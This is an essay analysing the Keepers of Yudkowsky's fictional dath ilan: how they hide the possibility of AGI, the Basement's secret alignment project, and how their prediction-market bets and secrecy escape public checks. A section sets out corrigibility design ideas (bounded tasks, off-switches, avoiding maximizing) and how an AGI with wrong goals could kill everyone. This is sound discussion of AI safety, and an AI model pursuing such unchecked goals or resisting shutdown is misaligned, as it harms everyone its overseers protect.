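# The Keepers of dath ilan: Yudkowsky's fictional guardians of dangerous knowledge

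## Who the Keepers are and where they appear

The Keepers are an order in dath ilan, a fictional parallel Earth created by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He has written about dath ilan since 2014. The Keepers train harder in rational thinking than anyone else in their world, hold knowledge they consider too dangerous to spread, and act as a counterweight to the world government. Much of what readers know about them comes from characters outside the order, who can only guess at its secrets.

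Dath ilan is a thought experiment about coordination, the ability of people to act together when acting separately would leave everyone worse off. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *dath ilan* describes its technology as no better than Earth's and perhaps slightly behind, but its policies as much better. A billion people live in a single civilization, called Civilization, under one world government, called Governance. Children learn economics and decision theory (the mathematics of choosing well) at school. TV Tropes explains that the name is deliberately lower-case because, in the dath ilani language, it lacks the marker that a person's name would carry, as Civilization decided not to turn itself into a hive mind.

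### From the "confession" to planecrash

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan on April 1, 2014, in a Tumblr post titled "My April Fool's Day Confession". In it, he claimed to be an average man from dath ilan who had woken up in Yudkowsky's body and had invented none of the ideas that Earth credited to him. Thomas Kwa's *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a compilation of passages from the dath ilan texts, reproduces the narrator's remarks on existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival. The narrator says that nobody at home discussed these risks, and supposes that "the serious people and the shadarak" had decided that public discussion would not help.

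These two groups fill the role that Keepers have in later texts. The narrator also mentions a "200-year road" to the shadarak, which suggests that a society has to develop the institution over generations. He was an ordinary citizen with no inside knowledge, he noticed a silence only after he had left, and he says that he is hypothesizing.

On April Fool's Day 2021, Yudkowsky resumed the role to answer readers' questions on Facebook. Ben Pace republished the exchange on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, as "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA". *Dath Ilan*, an older wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Ravid, notes that the exchange added much detail about the world and changed some of its backstory. The guardians of dangerous knowledge changed little. When a reader asked for the parallel Earth's biggest problem, Yudkowsky answered in character that he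 would "assume" the "Senior Very Serious People" considered one big problem to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. His main evidence was again that nobody had ever talked about it.

The Keepers appear under that name in Yudkowsky's glowfic, a form of fiction that several authors write by taking turns posting in a forum thread. He signs his posts "Iarwain". Two early threads follow Thellim, a dath ilani who finds herself in other worlds. She is in a fantasy kingdom in "a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court", which remained unfinished, and in a setting called Eclipse in "but hurting people is wrong". Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* credits both threads to Iarwain and a second author, Alicorn.

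One passage about Thellim's world is set a few generations before her birth. The highest of the Keepers calls the nine Legislators of Governance to a secret meeting. Soon afterwards, she and the Nine summon the 324 Representatives to a closed emergency assembly, where she asks for drastic measures without giving the reason. In the texts from 2014 and 2021, a displaced citizen inferred from a silence that somebody must be keeping secrets. Here a narrator reports the secrecy directly, so the passage is better evidence of what is true in the fiction than any character's theory.

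As the threads accumulated, Yudkowsky rebuilt the setting on a new premise, that the median person in dath ilan is Yudkowsky himself. An average passer-by, moved to Earth as a child, would grow up to invent his decision theory. He also added the history screen, dath ilan's removal of its own past from public knowledge, which the 2014 post had lacked. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* therefore warns that details from the early threads may not hold later. One of its examples, sadomasochism, bears directly on the Keepers' work. Dath ilani characters in the first threads had never heard of it, but in the later version their society treats the concept as harmful knowledge because the numbers of sadists and masochists are so badly matched.

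Most of the later detail about the Keepers comes from planecrash, a very long glowfic also known as Project Lawful, which Yudkowsky wrote with an author who uses the name lintamande. It was still running in April 2022. Its hero, Keltham, is a young dath ilani who dies in a plane crash and wakes in Cheliax, a country in the fantasy world of Golarion whose rulers serve Hell. The rulers set out to extract everything he knows while hiding from him what kind of state they run. Keltham spends much of the story explaining dath ilan to the people he meets, and the Keepers come up often. He respects them and has thought about them, but he is not one himself, so he explains what they do as a well-educated member of the public would.

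Other writers have also used the setting. Swimmer963 created Merrin, a dath ilani medical worker, and wrote a long hospital story set in dath ilan. Glowfic Wiki labels that story "dubiously canonical", and Yudkowsky has declared at least one other thread non-canonical. A detail about the Keepers that appears only in such threads is weak evidence of how he imagines them.

### The order's place in dath ilan

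Both wiki entries describe the Keepers as a group with much more rigorous rationality training than others, which acts as a counterbalance to Governance. Every citizen gets some rationality training, because it is part of the ordinary school curriculum, but Keepers take it much further. The shared training makes the public's deference to Keepers easier to understand, because people who have had some of it can form an idea of what more would do.

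The planecrash thread *the meeting of their minds* briefly shows one use for that skill. Keltham has concluded that he must be ready to destroy all of Creation if that is what it takes to end Hell, and his principles now conflict so badly that his personality has fragmented. He stays sane by deciding to, which his upbringing taught him works only as a stopgap. After such damage, the narration says, "You're supposed to have help from a Keeper" to put yourself together in a way that makes sense. Golarion has no Keepers, so he does the repair alone and, by his own judgement, imperfectly. The passage suggests that besides guarding dangerous knowledge, Keepers understand how minds break, and ordinary people can expect their help in recovering.

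It is less clear how the Keepers act as a counterweight to Governance. Neither entry mentions a veto, a court or a power to dismiss officials. The highest Keeper can evidently convene the nine Legislators, and the order can influence policy by betting on prediction markets, whose prices dath ilan uses as forecasts. The population also acts as a check by holding the annual Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival, a rehearsal for removing its rulers by force of numbers. The festival guards against government misbehavior that citizens can see, but it is of little use against dangers they don't know about, where the Keepers are largely the only check.

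The invention of nuclear weapons in dath ilan is one example of the Keepers' role. According to the Alignment Forum entry, dath ilan's counterpart to Leo Szilard had the idea for the weapons and eventually told Governance, but "she talked to the Keepers first". The real Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and saw its military use at once. He assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb.

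The entry does not include what the Keepers advised or how long "eventually" was. The order of the two conversations still matters, because Governance learned of the bomb only after someone outside it had considered what the news would do. Szilard, on Earth, had to choose between publishing his idea, keeping quiet and giving it to a military, whereas the dath ilani physicist could consult people who were used to dangerous ideas and did not command the weapons that might result.

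Earth has a modest version of this habit. People who find a security flaw in software often warn the company privately and publish later, to give it time to fix the flaw. Liu and Writer, in a script on dangerous knowledge for the video channel Rational Animations, use this as a model for telling a trusted person or organization before telling the world. They add that the delay can't last forever, since someone hostile may find the same flaw. Dath ilan's Szilard would have faced the same limit, because others studying physics could have made the same discovery.

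Keltham supplies the best-known picture of the Keepers in an emergency. To explain to his hosts why obedience to a tyrant baffles him, he asks them to imagine a dath ilani city whose people all wake one morning with false memories. They believe that the city has a pharaoh, that he may order any woman off the street to his chambers, and that this has been so for decades. Keltham doubts the pharaoh would last long enough to give his first order. Somebody would wonder over breakfast why they had a pharaoh at all. Within an hour he would be gone, and the citizens would have worked out that someone had altered their memories, because the history they remembered made no sense. Keltham is confident of this even though his own world has closed its past to him. The citizens would then alert Exception Handling, the dath ilani emergency service, and "half the Keepers on the planet" would arrive to find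 out what sort of alien invasion was under way.

The example is a joke and a boast, and so far as Keltham knows, nothing like it has happened in dath ilan. In it, the citizens depose the tyrant without help, but they need the Keepers to investigate a power that can rewrite minds. They can't safely do this themselves because their own minds are among those rewritten.

### Two kinds of dangerous knowledge

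Kwa's compilation describes the Keepers as "people whose job it is to think carefully about infohazards and other unwieldy ideas". Infohazard is short for information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. He meant a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, which also do damage but which better information can remedy, because with an infohazard the accurate information is itself the source of the risk.

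Some infohazards harm the person who learns them. For example, a reader who hears the ending of a detective novel too early loses the pleasure of finding out. Liu and Writer, following a classification by the researcher Anders Sandberg, point out that this harm depends on the person's situation, since a spoiler doesn't harm someone who never meant to read the book. Other knowledge would hurt almost anyone, as a disturbing image does. Warning labels help a lot with both kinds, because people who understand the risk to themselves have a reason to avoid the information.

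Other infohazards leave the knower unharmed but endanger everyone else. Yudkowsky calls these "exfohazards". A neighbour's alarm code doesn't harm the person who knows it, but it could harm the neighbour if a burglar gets it. Fentanyl is a much more serious example. In the 1990s someone anonymously published a simpler way to make the drug, and illegal laboratories used it to produce far more, which contributed to the present wave of overdose deaths. A careless person with the right recipe can do as much damage as a malicious one. Warning labels don't work on exfohazards and may even attract readers, because the people most eager to read on include those one would least want to read them.

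The Keepers deal with both hazards to the knower and hazards to others. In the revised dath ilan, knowledge of sadomasochism is a hazard to the knower, because a person might discover a desire that hardly anyone alive could share. AGI is the main hazard to others. If a machine more capable than its makers pursued the wrong goals, it could kill everyone, including the vast majority who had never heard of it, so the Keepers and the heads of Governance hide the fact that such a machine is possible.

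The Keepers' motive is less clear for computing, a subject close to AGI. In planecrash, Keltham recalls that they oppose a stronger push to teach "computer-science" to average children, even once his generation's children turn out slightly smarter. The only reason they give the public is that people would later vote it a bad idea. Keltham doesn't know what they fear, but his best guess is that the subject may reshape some people's thoughts "in some internally-damaging direction", and that the Keepers would naturally avoid spelling out how. He finds this quite credible, having grown up among people who accept that some ideas injure those who think them. Readers who know about the secret of AGI will suspect instead that the Keepers fear a population full of programmers would eventually produce someone who builds it. No Keeper confirms either reading. If those readers are right, Keltham has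 used a familiar kind of danger, ideas that hurt the people who know them, to explain away the hiding of an idea that threatens everybody, and no one had to lie to him.

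## Hiding the possibility of AGI

The secret dates from the emergency assembly held a few generations before Thellim's birth. There the highest Keeper, with the nine Legislators beside her, asked the 324 Representatives to change the direction of their civilization. She told them the universe had proved harsher, colder and more dangerous than people had hoped, and that civilization would have to turn much of its effort "away from thriving, and toward surviving".

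Her plan called for controls, slowdowns and halts on several major technologies. Enforcing them would require far more pervasive electronic surveillance than anyone had ever considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smart people, in that generation and later ones, would pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a new secret project under maximum security. Yudkowsky doesn't define "smart people", but even if he meant only the smartest one percent of a billion people, a fifth of them would be two million.

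The Representatives could in principle hear the reasons, but telling them then would have added to the risk because nobody had yet set up a way to stop the information from spreading. They had to approve the secrecy measures before anyone could safely tell them what the measures were for. They did so after the highest Keeper's suicide convinced them that the danger was grave.

The controls are most visible in computing. The narrator of the 2014 post recalls that progress in computers stalled about ten years before he left, and he is "reasonably certain" that dath ilan could have built faster chips if the serious people had thought it wise. Such a recent stall doesn't fit well with controls that began generations ago, unless the limits on chips came late. Yudkowsky may also have changed the backstory between the two texts.

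The history screen is harder to connect to the founding meeting. Keltham doesn't know why his ancestors hid the old books and mothballed the old cities. Some readers infer from hints in planecrash that the screen removed common knowledge about AI to give the secret project more time. This inference is plausible because a history of technology would show who first proposed thinking machines and how fast computers had improved before somebody slowed their progress.

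### The Basement of the World

The secret project is based in the Basement of the World. Yudkowsky describes its thinking in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a passage of planecrash that readers later republished on its own. Corrigibility is the quality that lets people correct an AI or switch it off. The Basement's researchers have worked out how they would build a "Limited Creation", a deliberately restricted AI, if they had to do so quickly. They haven't built one in advance, because they think anyone who builds a bomb should expect it to explode.

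Their first design rule is that the machine's task should be bounded. An enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron, with no limit on time or effort, may flood the workshop to raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The machine should also settle for an adequate solution, because searching hard for the best one tends to lead to an extreme that breaks other things. It should have few side effects and avoid modelling other minds in detail. The researchers consider a working off-switch elementary, and they want every plan and device the machine produces to have one too, so that switching off the broom also stops any other brooms it has enchanted.

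### Teaching alignment without mentioning AI

A project that lasts for generations needs recruits, who have to grow up without hearing what it is about. Dath ilan's schools seem to prepare them anyway. In the 2021 exchange with readers, Yudkowsky's character says his general education "just happened to prepare" him to draw many correct conclusions about AGI as soon as somebody mentioned it. His teachers had claimed that the material, notably orthogonality and Goodhart's Curse, was about hypothetical aliens and economic dysfunction.

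The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A class can study this without mentioning computers by imagining aliens who have mastered spaceflight but care only about growing moss. Students who learn not to expect kindness from clever aliens will not expect it from a clever machine either. Dath ilan's annual Alien Invasion Rehearsal Festival, a holiday listed in Yudkowsky and Ravid's wiki entry, also gives the whole population an innocent reason to think about hostile minds.

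Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If a ministry pays schools by exam results, teachers will drill students for the exam, and results will rise faster than learning. Yudkowsky uses the term "Goodhart's Curse" for a more severe form, in which a powerful machine searching for the highest score on an imperfect measure of what people want tends to find the cases where the measure is most wrong. A student who has seen exam targets distort teaching already has much of the argument for why a more capable AI can be more dangerous.

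The 2014 narrator adds a third subject, reflective consistency. A way of making decisions is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would choose to keep it even if the agent could rewrite its own mind. He recalls that this rather technical idea got a surprising amount of publicity.

Neither narrator has seen a lesson plan or spoken to anyone who wrote one, and schools could teach about aliens and bad incentives simply because both are interesting. The narrators' testimony is better evidence of the lessons' effect than of their purpose. After those lessons, an average citizen could reason about AGI almost at once.

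### The case for secrecy

No character sets out the whole argument for hiding AGI. It seems to need five premises:

1. Knowing that AGI is possible makes it arrive sooner.
2. People can build AGI before they know how to align it.
3. A closed group can do the alignment work well.
4. The group can keep the secret for generations.
5. Secrecy costs less than the danger it averts.

Even without knowing how to build AGI, researchers who learn that it is possible know that their effort may pay off, and investors have a reason to fund them. A hint would be more dangerous in dath ilan than on Earth. According to Yudkowsky and Ravid, the average IQ there is 143 in Earth's terms, a score that about one person in 500 reaches here, so half a billion people could pursue the hint with at least that much ability. But anyone who watches computers take over one mental task after another can infer without a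 hint that AGI is possible. Keeping quiet about AGI therefore does little good unless someone also holds back computers, as the highest Keeper proposed. One reader has remarked that Yudkowsky's own warnings made many people on Earth notice AGI and its possible rewards. If so, his career is evidence that spreading the idea of AGI is dangerous.

Yudkowsky also argues outside his fiction that AGI can come before alignment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, mainly argues that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than humans at everything. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, argues that the only question that matters about such a book is whether it is right. The worry arises because builders can make a machine powerful just by making it effective at reaching goals, but to make it safe they must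 also get the goals right.

The corrigibility passage gives an odd illustration of how hard the second job might be. Even if the Basement's researchers could write down everything people value, they would not put it into a machine they had to build in a rush. A machine that maximizes human values is very close in design to one that minimizes them, because both need an exact description of those values. A single sign error could turn one into the other. This thought experiment can't show how likely such a failure is. A reader who expects alignment to improve along with capability will see much less reason to keep AGI secret.

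Alignment research has its own reason for secrecy. An insight into how to make a machine pursue a goal may also help someone build a more capable machine, so publication could help careless developers as much as careful ones. But secrecy also excludes outside critics, and in this field a flaw that everyone has missed might kill everyone. Looking back, the 2014 narrator guesses that his world's authorities saw this problem and publicized reflective consistency so that as many people as possible would examine the basic theory their AI developers were using. If he is right, they published the mathematics without revealing its purpose. Outsiders could then find a contradiction in the theory, but they couldn't judge whether it suited a machine they didn't know about.

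The Basement has other ways to make up for the missing critics. It has so many people that it could set rival teams to attack one another's work. It also has time, since nobody outside is racing to build the same thing. A secret laboratory with competitors would not have that time, and probably would not have as many people.

Yudkowsky rates the project's chances very highly. Dath ilan preserves nearly all its dead by freezing them, and permanently loses only about a hundred people a year. Prediction markets open to the Keepers give a 97 percent chance that the frozen will be revived. Yudkowsky has confirmed that he takes this to mean dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 percent of possible worlds. Readers have objected that a civilization that never builds AGI might revive the frozen by other means. Yudkowsky also made up the number for a fictional world, so it is not evidence that secret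 research works.

### What the silence gives away

The hardest premise to believe is that the secret can last, because both of Yudkowsky's displaced men notice signs of it. The 2014 narrator is struck that the serious people were silent about nanotechnology, engineered viruses and advanced machine intelligence. He is sure they had enough imagination to think of these, so he finds the silence "conspicuous in retrospect". In Golarion, where gods are real, Keltham realizes that he knows no standard speculations about "hypothetical superagents", although many people could have come up with them and they raise interesting questions. He wonders whether dath ilan used to have gods, and whether the screen exists to stop people from learning enough to pray to them.

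In a society full of clever people who love to speculate, the absence of stories about thinking machines suggests that somebody has intervened, because one would expect such people to tell them. The same absence would mean very little in an incurious society. The Keepers' success at educating the public therefore makes the possibility of AGI harder to hide.

Still, Keltham's theory shows that someone can notice an omission without working out what was omitted. He correctly suspects that his world is hiding something about minds far greater than human ones, but he guesses that the secret is gods. Both men also noticed nothing until they had left home. The people they left behind have no second world to compare with their own, and the lessons about aliens cover part of what their world leaves out.

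The measures leave other traces. Anyone who keeps count can see if a fifth of the ablest people quit their careers, and the stall in computing would be awkward to explain. One reader objected that the company with the fastest computers normally drives its rivals out of business, so only an agreement among all the manufacturers could stop progress, and such an agreement would be conspicuous. Another replied that where intellectuals understand why some subjects should stay out of public discussion, even the fringes might keep quiet. *review planecrash*, a long essay on the story, identifies this kind of cooperation as the basic premise of dath ilan, where people can agree to change course together and then keep to the agreement even when they would gain by cheating. That answers the objection within the fiction, but not for a society that lacks this ability.

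The secret is also more likely to escape the longer it must be kept. A secret with a one percent chance of escaping each year has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. The Keepers can hardly prevent every independent discovery over several generations, so they need discoverers to keep quiet or report to them. Training ordinary citizens to handle dangerous ideas may matter more for this than surveillance.

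### What the secret costs

Slowing technology deprives people of medicines and comforts they could have had. Surveillance built for one purpose can still be used for others, and two million or more able people do no public work. The measures against AGI also create a political problem. *review planecrash* says the designers of Governance found that every voter must be able to talk to the Delegate who holds their vote and get an answer. Delegates cannot answer questions about these measures, since even the Representatives, two levels higher, agreed to them without hearing the reasons.

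These sacrifices have to be weighed against the risk of human extinction. In a population of a billion, lowering that risk by one percentage point saves ten million lives on average, not counting future generations. This explains why the highest Keeper felt able to ask for so much. It also makes the argument easy to abuse, because almost any measure looks minor next to extinction. It is fairer to judge each measure separately by how much danger it removes. Slower chips do well by this standard if the earlier premises hold, because they directly give the Basement more time, while the loss of all recorded history does badly.

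Ozy Brennan's comic short story *dark ilan* is about that weakness. It is fan fiction, so its details don't show what Yudkowsky intended, but it criticizes the screen more fully than any other dath ilan fiction. Its hero, Vellam, has average intelligence and figured out the AGI secret while working as a cheese inspector. He kept it to himself for two years, then reported it because he would rather live in isolation than keep inspecting cheese. He now lives in the Basement, where one in ten residents also discovered the secret on their own.

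Vellam tells a Keeper that hiding history makes no sense. The public in the story already has self-driving cars, computer vision and programs that trade on prediction markets, which are much bigger hints that a thinking machine is possible than knowing whether fire came before agriculture. The Keeper replies that the main danger is the speed of progress. Ordinary people believe that computers improve slowly or not at all, and they would learn otherwise from history. Vellam answers that the faster computers developed, the less history anyone has to hide, so hiding the century or two before the first computer would be enough. When she brings up engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, he asks whether engineered pandemics appeared at the same time as writing.

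Keepers in the story swear never to lie, although they may mislead with accurate statements. Vellam therefore pays attention to what this Keeper leaves out. She has criticized his assumptions and his evidence but has not told him he is wrong, and he takes that as confirmation.

In Brennan's story, the real secret is that the universe is full of superintelligences that do not share human values. People throughout history bargained with them for power, knowledge or revenge, and the Keepers could think of no way to hide the evidence except to hide all of history. AGI is a minor secret, safe enough to serve as a test of character for those who discover it. Magic is also real, and cats are intelligent but would rather humans didn't know. The jokes make a serious complaint that hiding all of history is out of proportion to the danger of AGI, since Brennan has to invent a danger that was present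 throughout history to justify it.

Wanting to disguise the secret could explain why the Keepers hid more than the history of computing, but it doesn't explain why they hid the ancient world as well. If the records stopped a century before the first computer, a curious reader would ask what happened next, and the date of the gap would point to what it concealed. A longer gap gives less away, but the Keepers could get much the same protection by hiding only the last thousand years.

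The Keepers only need dath ilan to forget its computers. A better explanation for why it has also forgotten its tyrants is that Yudkowsky's plots depend on it. Yudkowsky and Ravid note that, because of the screen, dath ilani characters who land in Golarion, on Earth or in the fantasy world of Valdemar have little idea of what a badly coordinated society looks like, and must learn from experience. If Keltham had read about ancient tyrants, he would have known what to look for in Cheliax, and his hosts would have found it much harder to fool him.

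## Trusting people who cannot give their reasons

A corrupt order of Keepers would benefit from the same ignorance that helped the rulers of Cheliax fool Keltham. The history screen hides every past case in which the guardians of a secret lied about it or exaggerated it to gain power. Dath ilani have to judge the Keepers without these precedents and, on the most important subjects, without hearing their reasons. A corrupt Keeper who stops a useful project can cite public safety as the reason for not explaining the decision, just as a wise Keeper can when stopping a dangerous one.

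### Betting without explaining

Keepers can warn people by betting. In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who thinks the event has a 60 percent chance will buy at any price below 60 cents. Someone with secret knowledge can move the price by trading, and everybody else sees the new price without learning the secret.

Markets can also forecast the results of a decision that nobody has made yet. For the extra "computer-science" lessons that Keltham mentions, traders bet on whether people would later vote that teaching them was a bad idea. The Keepers bet that they would. The price rises, and Civilization leaves its lessons unchanged because the market predicts regret. Keltham has seen Keepers make such unexplained bets in markets he was following himself. He says that what they bet against largely doesn't get done.

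The Keepers can move a market price without having enough money to outbid the whole population. Most traders won't bet against them, because they expect to lose to somebody better informed. One reader objected that such a price is a press statement from the Keepers rather than a market forecast. That is largely right on subjects where only Keepers have the facts, but a bet, unlike a press statement, loses the Keeper money if it turns out to be wrong.

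When the Keepers bet against a proposal, the bet often won't be settled. Keltham doesn't explain how dath ilan settles these markets, but in the usual design traders get their money back if nobody carries out the proposal. If a bet against computing lessons stops the lessons, nobody ever votes on whether they were a mistake, and the Keepers lose nothing even if they were lying. Civilization could test the Keepers by going ahead with a small random share of the proposals they oppose, or by trying the lessons in one city. That would be reasonable if the lessons might upset some pupils but reckless if one pupil might eventually build an AGI, and the public doesn't know which danger the Keepers have in mind.

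*Prediction Markets Are Inputs, Not the Cognition Layer*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the link between thinking and decisions is the part of dath ilan most worth copying. It contrasts the Netherlands with Finland, its cautionary example. The Netherlands has contested for ten years how Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, treats social housing loans, and still leaves them out of its public debt. Finland has a comparable system but accepted Eurostat's view in three years, because no Finnish institution had the job of asking what would follow. In dath ilan, the Keepers have that kind of job, and people act on their bets.

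A corrupt order could exploit the same link. Keltham concedes that if the Keepers were "Hypothetically Corrupted", they could be steering Civilization through their bets. He is somewhat reassured that opposing computing lessons doesn't obviously fit any plan for world domination. But he doesn't know that a machine could surpass human minds, so he can't see what an order might gain by being the only people who understand computers. A group that wanted AGI for itself would have good reason to discourage everyone else from learning about them.

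### What a bet gives away

A Keeper who bets on secret knowledge reveals a little of it. Keltham remarks that compiling a public list of the Keepers' inscrutable bets wouldn't be especially helpful. Such a list would guide anyone hunting for dangerous ideas. But an auditor would need the same list to see whether the unexplained bets tend to make the Keepers richer or more powerful.

A Keeper's bet reveals more about its topic when Keepers seldom bet against harmless topics. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 topics hide a grave danger, and Keepers bet against 90 percent of the dangerous topics and 10 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 18 bets against dangerous topics and 98 against harmless ones. Someone who sees one of these bets can raise their estimate of the chance that its topic is dangerous from 2 percent to about 16 percent (18 in 116). The topic is still probably harmless,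 but someone who sees all the bets has only 116 topics to search instead of 1,000, and those include 18 of the 20 dangerous ones.

The Keepers could make their bets less revealing by also betting against 45 percent of the harmless topics. That would be 441 bets against harmless topics, so a bet against a topic would raise the chance that it is dangerous to only 18 in 459, or about 4 percent. But Civilization would give up another 343 harmless things. The bets would also be weaker warnings, because cautious citizens, like searchers, would learn very little from them. And the Keepers would lose money on the decoys if anyone took the other side.

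Another reader replied that the Keepers should accept the leak. They keep AGI secret to stop people from building it, so if Civilization starts moving too fast on computers, silence would protect the secret but defeat its purpose. A misleading bet would be worse, since people act on the price. On this view, the Keepers' reputation for honesty lets them use a single bet to tell the public not to do something and not to ask too hard why. The argument is persuasive for a population that mostly complies, but less reassuring about the few who don't, since it may take only one of them to endanger others.

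On Earth, few people would treat an informed bet as a request not to ask questions. *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* describes how a market on the forecasting site Manifold revealed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI before its release. Its author interviewed some of the insiders who had traded on what they knew. Insiders have more reason to trade this way when the stakes are real money, and the sums are growing. *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that monthly trading rose from about $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion by January 2026. A greedy Keeper could profit in the same way, with the added advantage that people would change their plans to suit the bet.

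### The 97 percent price

Keltham's trust in the Keepers also explains why he believes that people in the future will almost certainly revive dath ilan's frozen dead. He would normally find a market price of 97 percent absurd for an event so far off, but he accepts it here because a flag on the market shows that Keepers may trade in it. He takes the price to mean that the Keepers think they could make thirty such statements and be wrong about one. He insists that 97 percent is the probability of the dead actually coming back, with every possible obstacle taken into account.

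Kwa inferred from the same price that dath ilan would solve alignment, and Yudkowsky privately confirmed this to him. An AGI with the wrong goals would probably kill the living and destroy the frozen. If revival has a 97 percent chance, all the disasters that could prevent it, including this one, have a combined chance of at most 3 percent.

The price limits the chance of catastrophe, but dath ilan could stay within that limit by never building AGI and reviving the frozen through ordinary research. One reader pointed out that the price would then be compatible with a less than 1 percent chance that dath ilan ever solves alignment. They also doubted that anyone could be 97 percent sure of restoring something as complicated as a brain without relying on very strong AI. If revival requires AGI, Kwa's inference holds. Yudkowsky's confirmation is good evidence of what he intends for his world,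 but it doesn't show that the conclusion follows from the price.

A market may also be unable to forecast extinction at all. *All space became a choir* is a fan-written thread in which a disaster from the game setting Warhammer 40,000 strikes dath ilan. Its narrator remarks that prediction markets have always been bad at predicting the destruction of dath ilan, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings. The market on revival could have the same problem. A trader who expects extinction has no reason to bet against revival, since the bet would never pay. The price may therefore reflect only the futures in which somebody survives to settle the bets.

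Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extinction has a 10 percent chance and that the survivors would revive the frozen in 97 percent of the remaining futures. The market could then stand at 97 percent while the true chance was about 87 percent. Keltham insists that the figure covers everything, but he can be right only if dath ilan has found a way to correct for this gap. The fan thread mentions some substitutes, such as collecting experts' forecasts without money, but its narrator admits that none truly measures the risk of destruction.

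Readers also disagreed about whether 97 percent was too confident. One noted that a thousand separate threats, each with a 0.003 percent chance, would account for the whole 3 percent. Another cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. *The Precipice* estimates the risk per thousand years at 1 in 100,000 for asteroids and comets and 1 in 1,000 for supervolcanoes. Dath ilani scientists could check figures like these without asking a Keeper. Most of the remaining doubt concerns dangers that people create themselves, and the Keepers hold the facts about those. Keltham supposes that the price reflects secret abilities the Keepers could use in an emergency, so he is relying on their own estimate of powers he has never seen.

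### The highest Keeper's suicide

Money was not enough at the emergency assembly, where the highest Keeper asked for sacrifices without giving reasons. She killed herself in a way that destroyed her brain. Dath ilani call this true suicide, because nobody can revive the person. They dread irreversible death so much that, according to Yudkowsky and Ravid's wiki entry on LessWrong, a murderer can call a government service, the Surreptitious Head Removers, to save the victim's head for freezing, and its staff swear not to report the crime.

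By dath ilani reasoning, the Representatives should have ignored her. The narrator explains that if leaders could get their proposals taken seriously by destroying their own brains, only people willing to do so would become leaders. Dath ilan would also be trading something sacred for something that isn't. The sensible policy is to ignore such an act, and a sensible leader will foresee this and not try it.

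Keltham takes the same kind of reasoning very seriously. In *the meeting of their minds*, he has long refused to dull his misery at the thought of destroying Creation. If he hurt less, he would be readier to do it, and the goddess Pharasma, whose Creation it is, might conclude that he had changed himself to extort something from her. He keeps the pain to show that he would act for his own reasons and not for leverage. The highest Keeper took no such care, since her death had no apparent purpose except to move the Representatives.

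The Keeper's death did move the Representatives. One reader saw a contradiction in this, because the second-highest body in Governance had broken a principle that every dath ilani child learns at least in outline. Another reader replied that the Representatives were very sure that Keepers are sane, and a sane person would not die to persuade people she expected to ignore her death. Either the best-trained mind in the world had failed, or she thought the danger was great enough to justify an exception even to this principle. The more the Representatives trusted her training, the more reason they had to believe the danger was real.

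Some invented numbers show how strong that evidence could be and how easily it could weaken. Suppose the Representatives first give a 1 percent chance to a danger this grave. They think a highest Keeper would kill herself in half the cases where the danger is real, and in one case in 10,000 where it isn't. Her death raises the chance to about 98 percent. Now suppose later Keepers learn that such deaths win votes, and the rate where the danger isn't real rises to one case in 100. The next suicide would raise a 1 percent chance to only about 34 percent. The first death was convincing because dath ilan had a policy of ignoring such deaths, and the Representatives weakened that policy by responding.

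Their decision is defensible as a single exception. The narrator says that agreeing would set the wrong incentives "in the world that was most probably the case", which allows for a less probable world where something matters more than incentives. A civilization facing extinction can reasonably accept a bad precedent. The history screen may also limit the damage, since in *All space became a choir* the suicide belongs to the true history that the public never sees. But the highest Keepers of later generations, who are best placed to copy it, would presumably know about it.

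Her death is better evidence of sincerity than of good judgement. She could not enjoy any power that the vote created, so she probably did not act out of personal greed. But a sincere person can still be mistaken, and the Representatives could not examine her argument. The Keepers also outlived her as an order and kept whatever influence the new measures gave them.

### Who checks the Keepers

The nine Legislators had the best chance of catching a mistake. They probably heard the reasons at their secret meeting with the highest Keeper, since they supported her at the assembly. Support from nine people outside the order is better evidence than a Keeper's word alone. But from then on, the Keepers and the heads of Governance were hiding the same facts, so two institutions that normally balance each other couldn't do it well on this subject.

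The Representatives were in a weaker position, but it could improve. The highest Keeper had withheld her reasons only until there were ways to contain the information. After that, the Representatives could in principle ask for the reasons and repeal the measures if they found the reasons poor. Temporary secrecy is much easier to justify than permanent secrecy, but a corrupt Keeper could keep postponing the disclosure. The Representatives would have been safer if they had set a date for it before they voted.

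Ordinary citizens rehearse overthrowing the government every year, which also shows whether they still could once Governance has pervasive surveillance. The rehearsal doesn't help them judge when they should. In Brennan's *dark ilan*, Vellam points out that Civilization has never had to overthrow Governance. The Keeper replies, as if laughing at a private joke, that Governance is doing a very good job. But citizens would also have seen no reason to overthrow bad rulers whose misdeeds were hidden from them.

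Vellam also notices that dath ilan teaches people to discount their suspicions. Every ten-year-old learns that Keepers continually face false allegations of conspiracy, because the Basement is full of people who are good at finding conspiracies. The lesson is reasonable, but people who learn to dismiss their own doubts as typical would also suit Keepers with something to hide. Vellam also complains that nobody has ever shown him a dangerous infohazard, even a small one. His school gave pupils a very sugary sweet to show them the pull of products designed to be irresistible, and he would expect a similar sample of harmful knowledge.

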